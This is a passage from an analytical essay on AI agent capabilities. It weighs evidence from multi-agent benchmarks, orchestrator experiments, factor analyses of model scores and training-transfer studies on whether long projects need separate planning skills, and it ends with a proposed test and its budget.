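*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested these ideas more systematically. It compared a single agent with four kinds of team: subagents under an orchestrator, agents that debated as equals, a mixture of the two, and agents that worked separately and had their answers joined. The tests used up to nine models on six benchmarks, with the same prompts and tools for every team. The table gives the range of average results across the four kinds of team.

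| Work | Team's score compared with a single agent's |
|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 57% to 81% higher |
| Web research | 35% lower to 9% higher |
| Common office tasks | 11% lower to 6% higher |
| Command-line tasks | 19% lower to 2% higher |
| Fixing software issues | 2% to 15% lower |
| Making objects in Minecraft | 39% to 70% lower |

Across all of them, teams did 0.3% worse on average. Kim and colleagues attribute the two extremes to how much each step depends on the one before. In the financial tasks, one agent can read a company's filings while another looks for news about regulation. To make a wall in Minecraft, an agent looks up the recipe, moves six blocks into a grid and then crafts the wall. Teams assigned the recipe to one agent and the inventory check to a second, though every agent could already see the inventory, so only the third did anything necessary. The two benchmarks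 had almost the same overall complexity score (0.41 and 0.42), which suggests that complexity alone doesn't explain the difference.

The Minecraft result could also be a failure of planning. A good orchestrator would have given the whole task to one subagent because it was too small to divide. The tasks were also short, averaging 4,800 tokens of reasoning per attempt. If Cotra's argument is right, we should expect tasks this short to divide badly, so the result is weak evidence about whether a month-long project would also divide badly.

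Kim and colleagues set out to give teams and single agents equal budgets, so the large gain in financial analysis probably didn't come only from using more tokens. It isn't clear how equal the budgets were in practice, because teams with an orchestrator averaged 27.7 turns and single agents only 7.2.

A larger team also leaves less of a fixed budget for each agent. The researchers fitted a curve in which the number of turns grows roughly with the team's size to the power 1.7, so going from five agents to ten roughly triples the number of turns. They concluded that in teams of more than three or four agents, each has too little left for reasoning. Cursor ran hundreds of agents, but its workers didn't talk to each other and the budget was enormous.

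Teams also tended not to help once a single agent succeeded at more than about 45% of a benchmark's tasks. This was the study's most robust finding. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) reports a similar pattern. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, splitting the work between a planner and an executor raised the success rate from 74.8% to 78.8% and the cost from $1.22 to $1.41 per task. The benefit was smaller for more capable models, and on GitLab, one of the platforms tested, Claude Opus 4.6 did worse with a separate planner.

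The general-competence view predicts this, since a stronger model would do the planning that a weaker one needed a separate planner for. But a planner adds little on tasks that a model can mostly do alone, and the same model might still need a planner for a project of several months.

### Experiments that changed the planner

*SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as orchestrators, each with the same pool of models to use as subagents. The orchestrator couldn't use tools or answer the question itself, and some of the information was available only to the subagents. Changing only the orchestrator could double the average score across eight kinds of task, from 25.2 with a small Qwen model to 50.5 with GPT-5.4.

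On hard maths problems, an orchestrator's score partly reflects its own ability at maths, because it can put a good idea for a proof into its instructions. Orchestrators also chose which models from the pool to use. GPT-5.4 was therefore not necessarily twice as good at planning.

One model, Claude Haiku 4.5, averaged 33.1 as an orchestrator and 23.8 alone. The difference was largest on questions about document collections averaging more than 200,000 tokens, where it scored 40.4 as an orchestrator and 16.1 alone. Dividing such a collection gives each subagent much less to read, which may matter more than a clever plan. Haiku did slightly better alone at downloading batches of files.

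A language model also scored how well the orchestrators divided the work, delegated it and combined the results. They consistently scored lowest on combining the results, which Newman would probably expect, because it requires understanding how the parts fit together. But Gao and colleagues improved performance on several tasks by giving orchestrators notes from earlier runs, including tips and descriptions of what each model was good at, so at least part of what the orchestrators lacked was knowledge that fits into a prompt.

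Two other experiments varied both the orchestrator and the subagents, and their results differ on which matters more. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (Żywot, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested small Qwen models on GAIA, a set of questions that require tools such as web search. Letting the orchestrator reason before acting raised the score from 12.7% to 23.0%, while letting only the subagents reason raised it to 15.8%. Once the orchestrator could reason, the size of the subagents hardly mattered, with scores of 23.0%, 23.0% and 23.6% for subagents of 1.7, 8 and 32 billion parameters. The researchers concluded that such systems are "planner-limited rather than executor-limited".

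However, reasoning also raised the score of a single agent with the same tools and no subagents, from 15.2% to 21.8%. Orchestrators that reasoned called subagents only 1.1 times per question, compared with 2.7 without reasoning, so they were probably doing most of the thinking themselves. The result may therefore show that reasoning helps, and that weak subagents do little harm when they are given little work.

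Kim and colleagues found the opposite on web research. In all three model families, weak orchestrators with strong subagents did better than strong orchestrators with weak subagents. With Anthropic's models, strong subagents even scored higher under a weak orchestrator (0.42) than under a strong one (0.32), though with 50 to 100 questions per team, that difference could be chance. The hard part of this benchmark may be searching, which the subagents do. If so, the two experiments don't really conflict, because whether planning or execution limits performance depends on the task. Neither experiment included anything like a project whose goal changes partway through.

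### Whether the scaffold is the limit

*The Horizon Gap*, a survey by Chen and colleagues, goes further and claims that the scaffold, rather than the model, often limits how long a task an agent can complete. Their reason is that the same model completes longer tasks in a better scaffold. This shows that scaffolds matter, but the survey leaves open whether they matter more than models. To find out, researchers have to vary the model as well.

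The controlled comparison gives the claim little support, at least for short tasks. Switching from a single agent to a team made almost no difference on average, while more capable models did better in every design. The claim is more plausible for work that doesn't fit in one context window, because an agent with nowhere to store its plan will lose it, no matter how well it plans.

If a simple scaffold does restore an agent's performance on long tasks, whether the agent lacked a skill depends on what the scaffold added:

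| What the scaffold adds | Example | Likely reason for the earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | A file that holds the plan | The agent could plan but lost the plan |
| A cue | An instruction to compare the result with the goal before finishing | The agent could judge its work but didn't do so unprompted |
| A decision | A rule for how many subagents a question deserves | The agent lacked judgement, and a person supplied it |

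Cursor's separate roles look mostly like cues, like an alarm that might have reminded the patients with frontal damage to switch tasks. Anthropic's rules about effort are decisions that people have already made for the agent. Such a rule takes little effort to write and has to be written only once, so a forecaster could reasonably count it as part of the system. But a rule about how many searches to run won't help an agent decide whether to abandon a product that nobody wants. If each new project needs new rules, people are still doing part of the planning.

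Most comparisons between a team and a single agent change several things at once. A fairer test would give the single agent as many tokens as the team and restart it regularly with its own notes, so that it also gets a fresh context. The designers would have to finish the prompts before seeing the test projects. Any advantage the team still had would be more likely to come from how it divided the work.

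Training can also replace part of a scaffold. Chen and colleagues describe a system called Plan-and-Act, whose developers observed that ordinary training doesn't teach language models to plan accurately. They trained a separate planner on examples of successful work, each labelled with a plan that would have led to it, and this made up much of the shortfall on long web tasks. The result suggests that the models lacked something that neither storage nor a cue would have supplied, though the developers could teach it without months-long projects.

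## Observations that would tell the two views apart

Both views can explain an agent's failure at a year-long product launch, so the failure is weak evidence for either. Results that the two views predict differently are more useful. Five tests come close to distinguishing the views, though each has a confound, meaning another cause that could produce the same result.

| Test | Separate-skills view predicts | General-competence view predicts | Main confound |
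|---|---|---|---|
| Compare progress on long, messy work with progress on short, clean work | Long, messy work falls further behind | Both improve at the same pace, perhaps with a delay | People give agents different tasks as the agents improve |
| Take models with equal scores on short tasks and see whether planning scores predict success at projects | They do | They add almost nothing | An imprecise short-task score hides differences in general ability |
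| Train a model only on short tasks, then test it on long ones | Long tasks barely improve | Long tasks improve too | The model may fail only because long runs contain more text than it has practised on |
| Replace only the planner | Planners with equal short-task scores get very different results from the same workers | They get similar results | One planner may do more of the work itself |
| Give an agent the parts of a project alone, then inside the project | It fails at parts it can do alone, even if someone corrects the earlier work | It does about as well once someone corrects the earlier work | A long, cluttered history lowers accuracy |

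Researchers have tried versions of the last two. Swapping the planner could double a team's score, and agents in HandsOffBench did worse on subtasks inside a project than on subtasks given separately, but neither experiment removed the confound. A low success rate on whole projects wouldn't support the separate-skills view either, unless it were clearly below the rate that independent failures on the parts would produce.

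Most of these tests would match the separate-skills view's predictions even if long projects only need far more of the skills that short tasks use. Training is the best way to tell the two possibilities apart. If the skills are shared, practice on short tasks that demand a lot of them should also improve performance on long projects.

### Progress on longer research tasks

In its November 2026 report, OpenAI estimated how often its agents completed research tasks on their own. The last column gives the odds ratio, calculated from the two rates.

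| Human work the task needs | March | October | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% | 2.9 |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% | 3.6 |

The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. For the shorter tasks, they rose from 0.30 (0.23/0.77) to 0.85 (0.46/0.54), a factor of 2.9. For the longer tasks, they rose from 0.15 to 0.54.

Odds are a better measure here than percentage points because, under METR's formula, the odds of success equal (h/t)^β, where h is the agent's horizon and t is the length of the task. If the horizon grows and β stays the same, the odds rise by the same factor at every length. If progress on longer tasks lagged, their odds would have risen by a smaller factor, but they rose by a larger one. With β at 1, the two factors imply that the horizon doubled every 3.8 to 4.6 months, close to the 4.5 months that Lifland and Jurkovic estimated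 in 2025 from METR's cleaner tasks.

This favours the general-competence view only mildly, partly because the tasks may have changed. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), OpenAI warned that some of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs but only 25% of those in writing inference code, the software that runs finished models. If researchers had delegated equal numbers of each and then moved to 70% monitoring, the combined success rate would have risen from 52% to 63% without the agents getting any better. The difference between the two odds ratios has a smaller effect than this 11-point rise. With a ratio of 2.9, the success rate on the longer tasks would have reached 30% instead of 35%.

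The figures also provide almost no evidence about work that takes weeks. The two groups of tasks differ in length by a factor of about two, while a working month is 28 times as long as a six-hour task. People had also usually scoped the tasks before an agent started. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that researchers rarely used agents for high-level planning between January and August. In September, OpenAI wrote that people still set its research priorities and judged which ideas to pursue. Fortune (2026) reports that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks at that time had needed at least one human intervention.

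The work that these success rates leave out shows some signs of change. Infobae reports that the researchers who worked on pretraining, the first stage of building a model, credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November, they described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said that his main idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. But researchers in two other areas still credited people with every idea they named, and some said that agents lack research taste. Recollections about two models are not enough to establish a trend.

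A fairer version of this test would fix the tasks in advance and include some that take weeks. METR's comparison used fixed tasks, and performance improved as fast on the messier ones as on the cleaner ones, but all the tasks were short compared with projects.

### Whether one ability explains most scores

If a single ability determined nearly every score, models that did equally well on short tasks would also plan equally well, so planning scores would predict nothing that short-task scores didn't already predict. Several analyses have looked for such an ability.

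Kwa and colleagues compared models' success rates on each of METR's tasks in 2025. The average correlation between two models was about 0.73, so models tended to succeed and fail at the same tasks. After they allowed for task length and each model's overall ability, the correlation fell to 0.38. Something besides length therefore makes certain tasks hard for most models. This fits both views, because models that all lacked the same project skill would all fail at the tasks that need it.

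Correlations between different tests are more relevant. Factor analysis is a way to find a small number of underlying quantities, called factors, that could account for them. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) applied it to the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks and found one factor that accounted for 75% of the variation. Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) used a related method on 19 models and five benchmarks and found that the first component explained 90%. The figure for people on batteries of cognitive tests is typically 40 to 60%.

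*CogBattery* (2026), which compares models with people on cognitive tasks, found two dimensions across 54 models, and the first component explained only 39% of the variation. It also reported a correlation for working memory of 0.08 in models and 0.32 in people, so abilities that go together in people may not go together in models.

The single factor may also mostly measure model size. In *CogBattery*, the first component correlated at about 0.80 with the logarithm of a model's parameter count. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, fitted a statistical model that separates a language model's size from its capabilities. The dominant factor disappeared, and the statistical model better predicted scores on benchmarks that were not used to fit it.

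Size and release date can make distinct skills look like one. Suppose that a model's short-task score is G + U and its planning score is G + V. G stands for everything that improves both scores as developers build larger and newer models, while U and V are independent and each have a variance of 1. The correlation between the two scores is then:

r = Var(G) / (Var(G) + 1)

G varies a lot in a sample that runs from small models of 2023 to the largest of 2026. If its variance is 9, the correlation is 0.9. Among models of similar size from the same few months, the variance of G might be 0.25, and the correlation would then be 0.2, even though the two skills are equally distinct in both samples.

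Krakauer gives three reasons to expect this problem. Developers design each model to improve on the last, so later models are better than early ones at everything. Models also learn from overlapping collections of internet text, and developers aim for high scores on known benchmarks. In his data, the first component explained 92% of the variation among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, but 64% among four models from the period when developers began training models to reason at length. We would expect this drop if skills had started to develop separately, but four models are far too few to show that they had.

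A general factor can also appear without any general ability. Krakauer mentions an old explanation by the psychologist Godfrey Thomson, in which each test draws on many small, independent abilities and two tests correlate because they share some of them. If all the abilities are equally important, and short tasks use 60 of them while projects use 50, with 30 in common, the correlation is 30/√(60 × 50), or about 0.55. An agent could then be excellent at short tasks and still lack the 20 abilities that projects use and short tasks don't.

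The five benchmarks in Krakauer's main analysis consist of exam questions, maths problems and short pieces of code, none of which resembles a project. A shared factor therefore shows only that short tests have a lot in common. The test in the table needs scores on real projects and a group of models that match on short tasks. To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5 between planning and project success, researchers would need about 29 such models. For a correlation of 0.3, they would need about 85. They would need more if some of the models were closely related. There are not that many leading models, so researchers would probably have to train variants of one model on different mixtures of tasks.

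### Training only on short tasks

Commercial models are trained on so much data that outsiders can't tell which long tasks it already covered. *The Physics of Multi-Turn Long-Horizon Planning* (Men, Jin and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by starting with an untrained model and generating all of its training data.

The model learned to make things in three artificial worlds involving alchemy, livestock farming and electronics. In the alchemy world, it received a list of ingredients, some of them useless, and had to make a particular potion. It combined ingredients into new items, then combined those, until it had made the potion. Short tasks took one to five steps, medium ones six to eight, and long ones nine or more. The tests used new combinations of familiar items, and the model had eight attempts at each task.

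After training only on short tasks, the model solved 93% of new short tasks at least once, but only 0.8% of middle-length tasks and no long ones. Adding 5% of the middle-length examples raised its success on middle-length tasks to 52%. With all the middle-length examples, it still solved only 2.7% of long tasks. Adding 5% of the long examples raised that to 11%, and adding 50% raised it to 79%.

Accumulated errors can't explain the collapse on middle tasks. On a single attempt, the model with only short training succeeded at 89.8% of short tasks, which average three steps. That implies a success rate of about 96.5% per step, or about 78% on a seven-step task, but the model succeeded at only 0.4% of middle tasks.

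This is the clearest evidence so far for the transfer claim, since practice on short tasks barely helped the model on longer ones. But the result also complicates the separate-skills view, because the longer tasks involved only more of the same steps, with no scoping or changes of goal. If transfer can fail even here, then a failure in a more realistic experiment wouldn't show that the missing skill was one that people associate with projects. The model may have been unable to continue a chain of reasoning beyond the lengths it had practised.

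The kind of practice mattered as well as its length. In a separate comparison, models that worked out how each step would change their situation before acting beat models that chose actions directly, by 9 percentage points on short tasks and 46 on long ones. When poor examples outnumbered good ones by two to one, success on medium and long tasks fell almost to zero, but the model could still do some of the short tasks, so testing only on those would have understated the damage. In later experiments, planning ability carried over to worlds where the model had not practised it, provided that those worlds called for compatible ways of planning.

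These tasks are very different from a product launch. The target was always clear, the recipes never changed, and the model had at most 20 steps. A person who knew the recipes might finish a long task in minutes. A large commercial model also starts with far more varied training, which may include long projects that people planned and carried out.

Other training experiments don't test whether skill transfers from short tasks to long ones, because they trained the missing ability directly. Chen, Wu and Leskovec taught models to handle instructions that arrive in pieces, and Plan-and-Act trained a better planner. To test transfer, researchers would have to train two copies of one capable model with the same computing budget, one on thousands of hour-long tasks and the other on a mixture that includes week-long ones, and then give both copies and the original the same projects. The general-competence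 view predicts that the copy trained only on short tasks will clearly beat the original.

### A stronger test

Varying the specification and the feedback in a benchmark such as MirrorCode would separate those two causes of failure. A stronger test would also vary the length of the work.

The test could use six software products that don't exist yet, each in three versions that would take a person 8, 40 and 160 hours to build from a full specification. Half of the agents would get that specification, and the other half would get a paragraph about what users want and access to a simulated customer who answers questions. Within each half, only some agents could check their overall score at any time. That makes 12 combinations for each product. All the work would be graded to the same standard, using hidden tests and reviewers who don't know who did it.

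Suppose that an agent with access to its score completes 80% of the eight-hour versions with a specification and 70% with only the paragraph. At 160 hours, it completes 60% with a specification. If vagueness reduces the odds of success by the same factor at every length, the agent should complete about 47% of the 160-hour versions with only the paragraph. A result of 10% would favour the separate-skills view, especially if the drop were just as large for models with better short-task scores. If the agent did well with the paragraph when it could check its score and badly when it could not, the main problem would be the lack of feedback rather than scoping.

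People have to attempt the same versions as the agents, because a vague 160-hour project leaves more to work out than a vague eight-hour one and so is harder for anyone. On the separate-skills view, agents should lose more than people do. The people should be as new to the product as the agents are, and their pay should not depend on speed. Kwa and colleagues found that their payment scheme had encouraged people to guess or give up early, and often fewer than half succeeded on longer tasks.

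A rough budget, with five models, comes to $3.4 million:

| Item | Assumptions | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Human attempts | Two people for each of the 72 versions, or 9,984 hours | $1.43 million |
| Agent runs | Four runs per model and version, at $100, $500 or $2,000 depending on length | $1.25 million |
| Grading | A language model grades all 1,584 results, and people spend 24 hours on each of 100 | $0.45 million |
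| Reading logs | 50 hours for each of 40 runs | $0.29 million |

The hourly rate is the $143.61 that Kwa and colleagues used for a Google engineer. The grading costs are based on PaperBench, a test in which agents replicate research papers. The Decoder's *LLMs struggle to match human researchers in paper replication test* reports that experts typically spent dozens of hours grading each submission, while a language model did the grading for $66 and matched their judgement with 83% accuracy. The allowance for logs comes from *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, whose team spent over 100 hours on the logs of two runs. If half the people fail and the researchers need two successes per version, the total rises to nearly $5 million.

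The 160-hour versions account for 77% of the human hours. Leaving them out would cut the cost of the human attempts to about $330,000, but the longest remaining version would take only one working week.

Even the full design could detect only large effects. For one model at one length, 48 runs would use the specification and 48 the paragraph, and chance alone could produce a gap of about 20 percentage points. The true margin is wider because repeated runs at the same project tend to end the same way. Any extra money would therefore be better spent on more products than on more runs of the same ones.
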